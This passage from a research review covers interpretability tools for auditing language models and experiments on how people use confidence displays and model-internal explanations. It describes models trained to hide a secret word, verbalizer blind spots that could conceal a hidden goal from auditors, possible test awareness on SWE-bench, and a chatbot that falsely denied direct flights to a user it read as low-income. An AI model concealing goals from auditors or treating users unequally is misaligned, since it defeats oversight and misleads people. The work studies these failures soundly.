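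The researchers then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, whose details the verbalizer, LIT, couldn't know. When a person's country fitted the name, LIT identified it 72% of the time. It had apparently guessed from the names, because accuracy fell to 3% after the researchers shuffled the details so that names gave no clue. With entirely made-up names and details, accuracy was zero for every question.

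The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. Only the verbalizer had learned the made-up biographies, so an accurate description of the target model's activations could not have contained their details. LIT still gave the favourite food from the biography in 45% of cases and the country in 12%, though some of these answers may have been lucky guesses.

Some of the failures may have occurred because the target model's activations contained little of this information in an accessible form. In a related test with at most ten possible answers per question, a linear probe on those activations reached only 18% to 38% accuracy. The study also tested only models with about 8 billion parameters.

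Bazzani and Mossing found more favourable results for NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the model was more accurate when given NLA explanations of its activations than when given the text itself. An NLA can therefore reveal information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use when asked directly. The information was also in the text, though, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

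The results were less encouraging for questions about why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing marked a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and tested whether the explanations showed that this hint had caused the model's error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their improvements to the method helped. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several techniques that use activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour.

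This test matters more for an explanation. It resembles how Mayne and colleagues measure faithfulness, and NLAs have not yet been shown to do better on it than reading the transcript.

### Blind spots after further training

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* that training an activation oracle on activations from the model that auditors want to examine can make the oracle worse.

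Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to play a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without saying it. An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B could often name the word from a game-playing model's activations. They then trained oracles on activations from the game-playing models. The table shows how often each oracle named the exact word in the version of the experiment with the clearest effect.

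| Activations used to train the oracle | Correct secret word |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% |

An oracle trained on a model whose secret word was "leaf" did badly at identifying "leaf" but could still identify other words. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", while the "moon" oracle favored "leaf". A linear probe could still detect the secret word inside the oracle, so the information was still there. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from some of its middle layers partly restored the right answer. The oracle had apparently learned not to report something that was always present during its training.

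The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret word. The study covered only five words and one base model, and it tested oracles rather than NLAs. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reported more success in the same kind of game. The researchers gave an NLA the difference between the activations of a game-playing model and those of the original model, and recovered the secret word for most models. Training the NLA on such differences improved the results further, even for models left out of that training.

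A verbalizer's blind spots matter for audits because a hidden goal could be present in every activation used to train the verbalizer. An auditor can't conclude that a model has no hidden goal just because the verbalizer doesn't mention one.

### Representations that a model can put into words

Verbalizers may also miss information that is hard to express in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A model might be unable to describe its trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations.

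In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied which internal representations a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of each output's gradient. The blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts. The researchers use these measurements to identify the concepts that the model is ready to express.

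The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space and compare it to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. In that theory, only a small part of the brain's activity is available for report and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) note in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers.

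The Jacobian lens gives better evidence of causal relevance than the logit lens, because it measures effects on the output. But it averages those effects over many contexts, so it doesn't show what influenced one particular answer. A concept in the J-space could be ready for use without affecting what the model writes next. And if most processing takes place outside this space, a complete list of its concepts would still leave out much of how the model reached its answer.

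An auditor could ask the model about its internal state instead of using a lens or a verbalizer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a correct answer wouldn't prove introspection, even if it depended on information that only the model had. Every calculation in a language model uses its activations. For example, a model that classifies a review as negative relies on its internal representation of the review, but nobody would say that it is observing this representation. Singh and colleagues use a strong sense of introspection, which requires a second representation that is about the first.

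Singh and colleagues applied this argument to an earlier experiment, in which Claude models could sometimes tell when researchers had added a concept to their activations. They repeated the experiment with open models and added a condition in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, but nobody changed its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an internal change in this condition too. The two models also failed to distinguish the two situations when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options. Their reports could therefore come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

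Researchers give a verbalizer access to an activation by inserting it into the prompt. This makes an accurate description possible but doesn't guarantee one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still see an advantage over asking the model, which might answer dishonestly or draw new conclusions from the whole conversation. They suspect that a verbalizer is less able to draw such conclusions because it receives only one activation, but they haven't proved this.

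### From a hypothesis to a statement of fact

A false hypothesis only wastes some of an auditor's time, as long as someone checks it. Verbalizers are useful for generating hypotheses because they can suggest a question nobody had thought to ask, such as why a model represents an English-speaking user as Russian. Anthropic's researchers try to confirm an explanation with other methods before they fully trust it.

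A user who reads the same text beside an answer has no such follow-up, so the text would need to be reliable by itself. At a minimum, this requires an estimate of how often such descriptions are right. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to make this estimate, using four oracles and the secret-word game. When an auditor could list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one worked best. For free text, agreement among twenty sampled answers gave the best-calibrated confidence, and tuning it took only five labelled words.

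Labelled examples are easy to produce for secret words, but nobody has them for a deployed model's true reasons. Agreement also offers little protection against blind spots, since Bersia and Gaintseva found that their oracles often remained confident when favouring the wrong word. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Any display for a long conversation would have to select a few activations, and the selection could change what the reader concludes.

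In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers found English prompts with foreign-language responses in the training data. On SWE-bench Verified, at least one of 50 explanations referred to a test in 26% of transcripts, but it remains a hypothesis that Claude knew it was being tested in those cases.

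## Experiments that showed people confidence information

A confidence score is only useful if it helps people make better decisions. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) describes an auditing tool that colours each token of a response by its probability, from dark green (at least 0.8) to red (below 0.2). The paper says this lets auditors who don't know the mathematics see immediately when a model is "guessing". But a token can also have a low probability because the model had several good ways to say the same thing. Only experiments with people can show how readers interpret the colours and act on them.

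### What the experiments measure

In most of these experiments, participants see a question and a system's answer, then give their own final answer. Researchers measure how often the final answer matches the system's (agreement) and how often it is correct (accuracy). Many also record whether participants check the system's answer, for example by opening a source, and ask how much they trust the system.

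Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I’m Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group never saw the system's answers but still matched them 58.4% of the time. Agreement alone therefore doesn't prove that people relied on the system, though a difference in agreement between groups can show that a display changed their behaviour. Self-reports of checking also need caution. Participants said they had used the linked sources about twice as often as they clicked on a link, perhaps because some read only the titles.

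More trust is a good result only when the system deserves it. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Suppose a system is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, and people accept a share $A_r$ of its right answers and a share $A_w$ of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{A_r + A_w}{2}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{A_r + (1 - A_w)}{2}$$

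If a display raises both shares by 10 percentage points, agreement rises by 10 points and accuracy doesn't change. Accuracy improves only if the gap between the shares widens.

Trust and accuracy can move in opposite directions, so a company that chooses its display by how much users like the system may reject the one that helps them most. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the system began half of its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Participants' desire to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8%.

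### Highlighted words

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested highlights based on token probabilities. They analysed answers from 192 people in the United States who had experience with language models but did not have a medical job. Each person answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone saw the same responses, which GPT-4o mini had written in advance and which were correct for four of the questions. Participants could open the links in a response or search the web before answering.

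The 192 participants formed four groups of 48. One group saw no confidence information, and the others each saw a different display:

- The word display coloured the background of each word in red, darker for a lower probability. Participants could point at a word to see its exact value and set a threshold below which the software showed no colour.
- The reasoning display split the response into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, drew them as a diagram and gave each an uncertainty score.
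- The whole-answer display was a bar with a single uncertainty score.

For the word display, the software averaged the log-probabilities of each word's tokens. For example, if a word's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their geometric mean is 0.71, so the display shows 29% uncertainty for that word.

| Display | Agreement | Accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
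| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |
| Reasoning | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |

Only the word display changed agreement significantly, raising it by 5.6 points. Since each participant answered eight questions, this is about one extra agreement for every two participants. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

The word display raised acceptance of right answers from 82.7% to 88.6% and acceptance of wrong answers from 51.7% to 57.3%. The two increases are almost equal, so the display made people accept more answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for the increase is only moderate, because Villavicencio and colleagues report it at the 5% significance level. They compared three displays on about a dozen outcomes, so one or two results this strong could arise by chance.

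When most words in a response have a high probability, readers see only a few words highlighted in red and may conclude that the rest is reliable. Some participants said they used the colours to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences between the displays. The word display used token probabilities, while the other two used verbalized confidence, which the researchers adjusted for the reasoning display. The three also looked completely different. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail requires its own method and that using one method for all three would create unrealistic displays. That is a fair reason to compare the displays as complete products. But they also note in their review of earlier work that developers can show token probabilities for single words, reasoning steps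 or a whole response, so they could have compared the three levels using the same underlying score.

### Highlights for programmers

Researchers can determine much more precisely in code whether a highlight marks an error. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to complete three short Python tasks. Each task came with code that contained errors, generated by Codex, an early OpenAI programming model. Every participant did one task without highlights, one with highlights on low-probability tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change. The researchers randomly assigned tasks to displays.

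To find the tokens that programmers were likely to change, the researchers had first asked nine other programmers to correct the same code, six per task. They highlighted a token if at least four of the six had changed it. They call this an edit model, though it is a record of the changes people made to these particular pieces of code. For the other display, they highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, a cutoff that marked about the same amount of code.

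| Measure | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The programmers finished significantly faster with the edit highlights than with the probability highlights. Their speed advantage over no highlights was marginally significant ($p = 0.066$), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hides part of the effect, because 70% of participants reached it without highlights or with probability highlights, compared with 44% with edit highlights.

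Highlighting low-probability code did no better than showing plain code on any of the main measures, because code can have a low probability without being wrong. For example, if the model has five equally good names for a new variable, none can have a probability above 0.2, so the software highlights whichever one the model picks. A programmer who sees the highlight then looks for an error that isn't there.

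Low probability also missed many real errors. In one task, the code used the keyword "end", which doesn't exist in Python, and wrote "true" and "false" without the capital letters that Python requires. The software left these tokens unmarked but highlighted "def", which correctly begins the function. A model that has started writing in the style of another programming language will give that language's keywords a high probability. In another task, the only fix needed to pass the tests was to delete an extra "0". The edit highlights marked just this character, while the probability highlights marked correct words such as "class" and "return".

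Participants seem to have noticed the difference. They kept 73.9% of the tokens marked by probability highlights, almost the same as the 76.8% of those tokens they kept without highlights. They kept 35.3% of the tokens marked by edit highlights, compared with 53.5% of those tokens without highlights. Programmers therefore changed marked code because it looked like it might be wrong, not just because it was coloured.

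The success of the edit highlights is a best case, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, because the highlights came from corrections of the same code used in the experiment. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody has corrected before. The researchers suggest training a model to do this on the edits that coding tools already record, but it would learn to find only the mistakes that programmers notice. The edit score also isn't a readout of the model's internals. Its success shows that programmers want to know which code they will need to edit, but not whether logits or activations could predict those edits well.

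Neither kind of highlight can mark missing code. The code for the task with the extra "0" also failed to handle a special case. About a quarter of participants submitted a solution with this gap, at similar rates for all three displays. Several participants said in interviews that they assumed unmarked code was correct. If readers of medical answers assumed the same, that would help explain why word highlights increased agreement in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues.

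### Confidence in a whole answer

With a single score for the whole answer, readers don't have to interpret scores for individual words. Earlier experiments with classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of categories, had encouraging results. Kim and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy as evidence that a classifier's confidence can help people match their trust to a prediction's reliability. They also cite 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues, in which numerical confidence helped people judge the sentiment of texts and answer questions better. A classifier's probability applies to its whole prediction, so it is much closer to what the reader wants to know than the probability of one word in a paragraph.

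Language models usually explain their answers without giving a numerical confidence score. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied whether readers can judge an answer from such explanations. The 301 participants read answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the model's own score. For multiple-choice questions, this score was the probability of the chosen letter, and for short trivia answers it was P(True), the model's rating of its own answer.

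With ordinary explanations, participants were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' internal scores did this fairly well. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may explain some of this overestimation, but it doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the trivia model was right on 63% of the selected questions but 85% of a larger sample. A person who knew roughly how accurate the model usually was would therefore have guessed too high.

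In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that expressed different levels of confidence, beginning with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants gave lower estimates when the wording was less certain. They also gave higher estimates for longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them recognise errors.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal score by keeping only the ratings where it already did. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations if the score was at most 0.65, "somewhat sure" if it was between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" if it was higher. The table compares the models' scores with people's estimates. Each cell gives the ECE (lower is better), followed by the AUROC (higher is better).

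| Model and questions | Model's internal score | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

Matched wording improved both measures for all three models. An internal score can therefore improve people's judgement even if they never see it as a number. But the comparison is partly a simulation, since no participant used a system whose wording consistently followed its score. People who used such a system might learn to rely on the wording more, and the experiment can't show how quickly.

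The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same ratings, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new data. For GPT-3.5, the ECE averaged 0.203 and the AUROC 0.649 across all the cutoffs they tried. Both are still better than for ordinary explanations, so the choice of cutoffs doesn't explain all of the improvement.

The explanations also differed in more than their opening phrase. The instructions asked the model to explain why it was or wasn't sure, and one of the "not sure" explanations ended by naming a different option as correct. Participants may have responded to such contradictions as well as to the stated confidence. In another experiment, with 81 people, the models rewrote their ordinary explanations in a more or less confident tone, and the results were similar.

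### Hedges that carry no information

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the system had no confidence score. The researchers took responses from Microsoft's search assistant, half of them wrong, and added hedges to a random half, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right. One group of participants saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", another saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems", and a third saw none.

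First-person hedges still raised accuracy by almost 9 percentage points, while agreement fell from 80.9% to 74.8%. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects, which were not significant. The researchers then looked separately at the questions that the system had answered correctly and incorrectly:

| Group | Participants' accuracy when the system was right | Participants' accuracy when the system was wrong |
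|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No access to the system | 77.9% | 64.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from questions the system got wrong, so the hedges reduced overreliance. But people who had never seen the system still did much better on those questions than people who saw the hedged answers.

A random hedge can help only because the system was wrong so often. Among participants who saw impersonal hedges, accuracy on questions the system got right was 94.8% without a hedge and 83.1% with one. On questions it got wrong, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 48.0%. If the system is right half the time, the hedge raises overall accuracy by about 2 percentage points. If people reacted the same way to a system that was right 90% of the time, the hedge would lower their accuracy by about 9 points, since most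 of the extra doubt would fall on correct answers. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis and are quite uncertain, but the direction of the argument doesn't depend on the exact values. For hedges to remain useful as systems improve, they need to be based on a score that predicts errors.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Signal | Event it refers to | Relation to errors | Other help available to readers |
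|---|---|---|---|
| Word highlights (Villavicencio and colleagues) | This word comes next | Not measured | Links, web search |
| Probability highlights (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | This piece of code comes next | Missed many errors | Programming skill, automatic tests |
| Edit highlights (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | A programmer will change this code | Close, because it came from the same tasks | Programming skill, automatic tests |
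| Matched wording (Steyvers and colleagues) | This answer is correct | AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 | Own knowledge only |
| Hedges (Kim and colleagues) | None | None, because they were random | Links, web search |

The event being predicted is probably an important part of the explanation. Of these studies, the programming experiment tests this best, because both kinds of highlight looked the same and covered about the same amount of the same code. Changing which tokens were highlighted was enough to make people faster. But the edit highlights also predicted their event unusually well, so it's unclear how much of the speedup came from the choice of event and how much from the quality of the prediction. Highlights from a weak edit model might have been no better than those based on token probabilities.

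People may also attribute the same doubt to different causes depending on how it is worded. When Kim and colleagues asked participants why the system had expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of those who saw "I'm not sure" mentioned limitations of the system, compared with 7.4% of those who saw "It's not clear". Participants who saw the impersonal wording more often blamed a difficult question or conflicting sources. A developer who wants to report that a model often gets a certain kind of question wrong should therefore avoid wording that makes the topic sound unsettled.

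Poor calibration may explain why word highlights raised acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. Villavicencio and colleagues used the raw scores and didn't measure how well these predicted errors. They acknowledge that better-calibrated scores might have led to different behaviour. GPT-4o mini wrote out its reasoning in these responses, and in other models, reasoning often pushes the probability of the final answer close to 1 even when the answer is wrong. If this also happened here, the words stating a wrong answer would have had little or no red highlighting. The study would then show that a poor signal doesn't help people, but it wouldn't rule out that a good one does.

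A signal can change people's behaviour without being calibrated, as the random hedges and the length of explanations show. Researchers therefore can't conclude that a display is informative just because people respond to it. They have to check whether people respond differently to right and wrong answers.

The effect of format is harder to determine, because most of these studies changed the format together with the underlying score. Programmers who saw sketches of other designs almost unanimously disliked exact percentages, and many liked shading with several levels. One said that 90% didn't feel much different from 80%. But these preferences don't show which format leads to better decisions. To test that, researchers would have to show different groups the same score, with known calibration, as a percentage, a colour or a phrase.

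### What readers can do with a warning

In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, matched wording made people's estimates more realistic but didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. One would expect this from readers who know less than the model. Suppose a model gives option C a calibrated probability of 0.40, and the other three options share the remaining 0.60. Someone with no knowledge of the subject has a 40% chance of being right with C and only a 20% chance with one of the others picked at random, so their best choice is to keep C even though it is probably wrong.

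The participants' behaviour fits this calculation. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time. The warning would have been valuable if participants could have left a question unanswered or asked an expert, but the experiment didn't offer these options.

A warning can make readers' answers more accurate when they have another source of information. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people without access to the system mostly searched the web and were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 50% for the system, so anything that led the other participants to doubt the system and look elsewhere was likely to help. Programmers are even better placed, because they can read the marked code, change it and run the tests.

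Participants in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues could also search the web, and many did even without a confidence display. One reported checking carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right. None of the displays improved accuracy, perhaps because more doubt doesn't help people who can't judge what they find.

The reasoning display also reduced checking. Participants clicked links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They said more often that they had based their answer on the AI's response, although they didn't agree with it more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest people used the diagram as a substitute for checking elsewhere. The scores in the diagram came from the same model as the answer, so an error in the model could have affected both.

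## Experiments that showed people model internals as explanations

An explanation can be faithful or plausible, and it can also have utility, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines as helping people reach a goal, such as making better decisions. Experiments with people can show whether a faithful explanation helps them, but not whether an explanation is faithful.

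### Data scientists and their tools

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested people who build models for a living, who should be among the best readers of such displays. The participants used two common tools that chart how a model uses its inputs. The models were simpler than neural networks, so the study is about reading charts rather than activations.

One tool showed a generalized additive model, or GAM, which adds up a separate function for each input:

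$$s(x) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

A chart of $f_1$ shows exactly what the first input contributes at each of its values. The other tool, SHAP, explained a model made of decision trees. It uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

Eleven data scientists each received a tutorial, one of the tools and a model that used 1994 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made the model's predictions spike at 38. Only four of the eleven identified this problem. Three noticed that the data included education twice, and one noticed that three different labels all meant "works for the federal government". Ten saw that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but this problem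 can be spotted without the tools.

Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. They tended to favour deploying the model even when they had noticed something suspicious or the researchers had shown them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists did this less often. Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and concluded that people over-trust and misuse these tools, partly because the tools are publicly available and produce charts.

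A GAM's charts are an exact picture of the model, so unfaithful explanations can't be the whole reason for these mistakes.

### Highlighted words and wrong advice

An explanation can make a model easier to predict without helping people catch its errors. Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it easier to predict a model's output when the model used few inputs, but were no more or less willing to follow it. Showing people too much of the model's workings could even lead them to follow it when it was wrong, apparently because of information overload.

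Explanations can also save time. In *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), people who labelled data could more than double their productivity with explanations. But by the paper's measure of trust, people relied too much on the model's predictions when judging film reviews, though not when sorting books into categories.

Many earlier experiments found that explanations made people more accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in these experiments were much better at the task than the participants. The table shows four of the paper's examples.

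| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition (accuracy) | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In every case, people would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. So anything that makes them accept more answers tends to improve their results, even if it doesn't help them recognise mistakes.

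Bansal and colleagues removed this advantage by selecting questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions.

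People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the overall change was minimal.

The pilot study is especially informative because its highlights were close to faithful by construction. Three groups of 50 people judged 50 beer reviews with the help of a logistic regression classifier. The researchers chose the highlights from the classifier's coefficients, which determine how each word contributes to the result. Even so, people who saw the words supporting the classifier's answer relied on the classifier more when it was wrong. If a review starts with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who sees only the praise highlighted may stop reading too early.

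Highlighting the words that supported each possible answer weakened this effect. Bansal and colleagues therefore tried an adaptive display, which highlighted evidence for one answer when the AI's confidence was high and for both when it was low. This display didn't significantly improve accuracy over the other explanations.

Neural networks make highlights harder to interpret, because words can matter in combination. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking system that finds the name "Rodney" both in a claim and in the evidence for it. Scores for individual words can't show that the system relied on the match.

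### A dashboard of the user's traits

Highlights leave readers to infer how the model interpreted the marked words, whereas a display based on probes can name something the model seems to represent. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a dashboard of this kind built for LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. It shows how the chatbot appears to represent its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

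The researchers trained the probes on 13,900 conversations that language models had written while playing users with assigned traits. To read a trait such as gender, the software adds the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" to the conversation and applies the probe to the activation at the sentence's last token. The dashboard shows the most likely category with a percentage. On synthetic conversations held back from training, the best probes' accuracy ranged from 94% for gender to 98% for age.

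Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, then used the chatbot to get advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They tried an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard, and one in which they could also change the displayed traits. After six turns of conversation, 78% of the dashboard's readings of age, gender and education matched what people reported about themselves. Averaged over all turns, the figure was 70.4% for men and 58.6% for women.

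These figures measure whether the model represented the user correctly. To explain an answer, the dashboard would have to show the representation of the user that shaped it, even if that representation was wrong. One man saw that the dashboard classed him as female while the chatbot kept suggesting dresses. Although the gender displayed was wrong, it probably reflected how the model represented him. Chen and colleagues observed several such cases.

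The researchers also tested whether the traits affect the chatbot's answers. They pushed the activations towards opposite traits, such as high and low socioeconomic status, and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its trait. With directions from the dashboard's probes, GPT-4 was right for 80% to 93% of the 30 questions per trait. With a second set of probes, which read the end of the user's message, it was right for 93% to 100%, so the researchers used these for the dashboard's controls. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

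The controls let participants run similar tests themselves. One asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low and got an 8-day trip instead. Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, including some that the researchers hadn't expected. The controls improved participants' understanding by letting them see an answer change instead of guessing the cause from a label. However, the controls set a trait to 0% or 100%, which may push the model harder than an ordinary conversation does.

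Eight participants were surprised that the chatbot had an internal model of them or that the model was so accurate, and five found it uncomfortable. Ten linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard was right about them. One said "when it was correct, it made me trust the chatbot more". Others lost trust when they discovered stereotyped answers. But a chatbot that guesses someone's age correctly can still give bad travel advice. The study was meant to collect reactions to a prototype, so it doesn't show whether people's trust became more appropriate.

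### A chart of the chatbot's own traits

In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used activations to predict a chatbot's personality. Eighty people each wrote a system prompt, the instructions that shape a chatbot's behaviour, for an emotional-support companion and then talked to it for ten minutes. Before the conversation, about half saw a circular chart of the traits their prompt was likely to produce, such as "empathetic", "sycophantic" (too eager to please) or "toxic".

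The chart relied on trait directions. To find the one for empathy, the researchers had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answer 40 questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be the opposite. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and took the difference, $b$. The score for a participant's prompt is the position along this direction of $a$, the activation at the prompt's last token:

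$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

If the activation is (2, 1) and the trait direction is (3, 4), their dot product is 10 and the direction's length is 5, so the score is 10/5 = 2. The researchers then divided each score by the highest score from prompts written to express the trait as strongly as possible. If that highest score were 4, the chart would show 50%.

Before seeing any chart, participants predicted how strongly their prompt would bring out each trait. The predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. On average, people expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging and honest, and less sycophantic and serious, than the scores indicated.

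People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7. But they wrote about as many versions of their prompts as the other group, averaging 1.64 compared with 1.58. The two groups' final chatbots had similar trait scores, and people who saw the chart felt no better able to predict unintended behaviour.

At the end, the group that saw the chart trusted their chatbot more, at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group. Karny and colleagues describe this as an effect of the chart, but the evidence is weak. The group with the chart had already reported somewhat more trust before seeing it, though not significantly more, and the change in trust during the experiment didn't differ significantly between the groups. The difference at the end was also the only significant one among ten comparisons of survey answers.

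### What "misjudged" means

People's predictions disagreed with the activation scores on 11 of 15 traits, which the study counted as misjudgments. Whether people were wrong about the chatbot depends on how well the scores predicted its behaviour.

Part of the disagreement could come from how the scores were scaled. Suppose a participant's prediction corresponds to 0.8 and the raw score is 2. Dividing by a maximum of 4 gives a displayed score of 0.5, so the participant seems to have overestimated the trait, but dividing by a maximum of 2.5 gives 0.8, which matches the prediction. The maximum depends on which prompts the researchers tried, and they noticed that shorter prompts gave more extreme scores even when the content was equivalent. They also acknowledge that converting people's ratings to the same scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

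Rescaling can't turn one trait into its opposite, so it wouldn't explain a case where someone expected an honest chatbot and the score indicated a sycophantic one. But people's predictions correlated with the scores for all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy, so they were clearly not guessing. In the terms used for confidence scores, their predictions had reasonable discrimination but poor calibration against the trait scores.

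To check the scores, the researchers had Claude Haiku write prompts that expressed each trait at levels from 1 to 5, then measured how much of the variation in the scores these levels explained ($R^2$). $R^2$ was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, toxicity and three other traits, about 0.56 for sycophancy and only 0.34 for hallucination. The scores were least reliable for two of the traits that matter most for safety. The researchers used the same prompts to choose the layer with the best results, so the figures are somewhat too favourable.

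Even a perfect $R^2$ would show only that the scores match the prompt's instructions, and a chatbot instructed to be honest can still say false things. To find out whether the participants or the scores were right, someone would have to rate the chatbot's replies without seeing the scores or the participants' judgments.

### Updating the chart during a conversation

The same researchers ran a larger experiment in 2026, published as *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*. They switched to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct because smaller models had behaved too inconsistently in conversation for reliable analysis. Those smaller models included the one from their chatbot-design study, which is another reason to doubt the earlier scores.

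The new study had 246 participants and six traits. Everyone first talked to a chatbot for ten minutes without a chart. In a second conversation, one group again had no chart, another saw a fixed chart based on the system prompt, and a third saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait. Participants rated the traits before and after each conversation. The researchers measured the error as the typical distance between the ratings and the activation scores:

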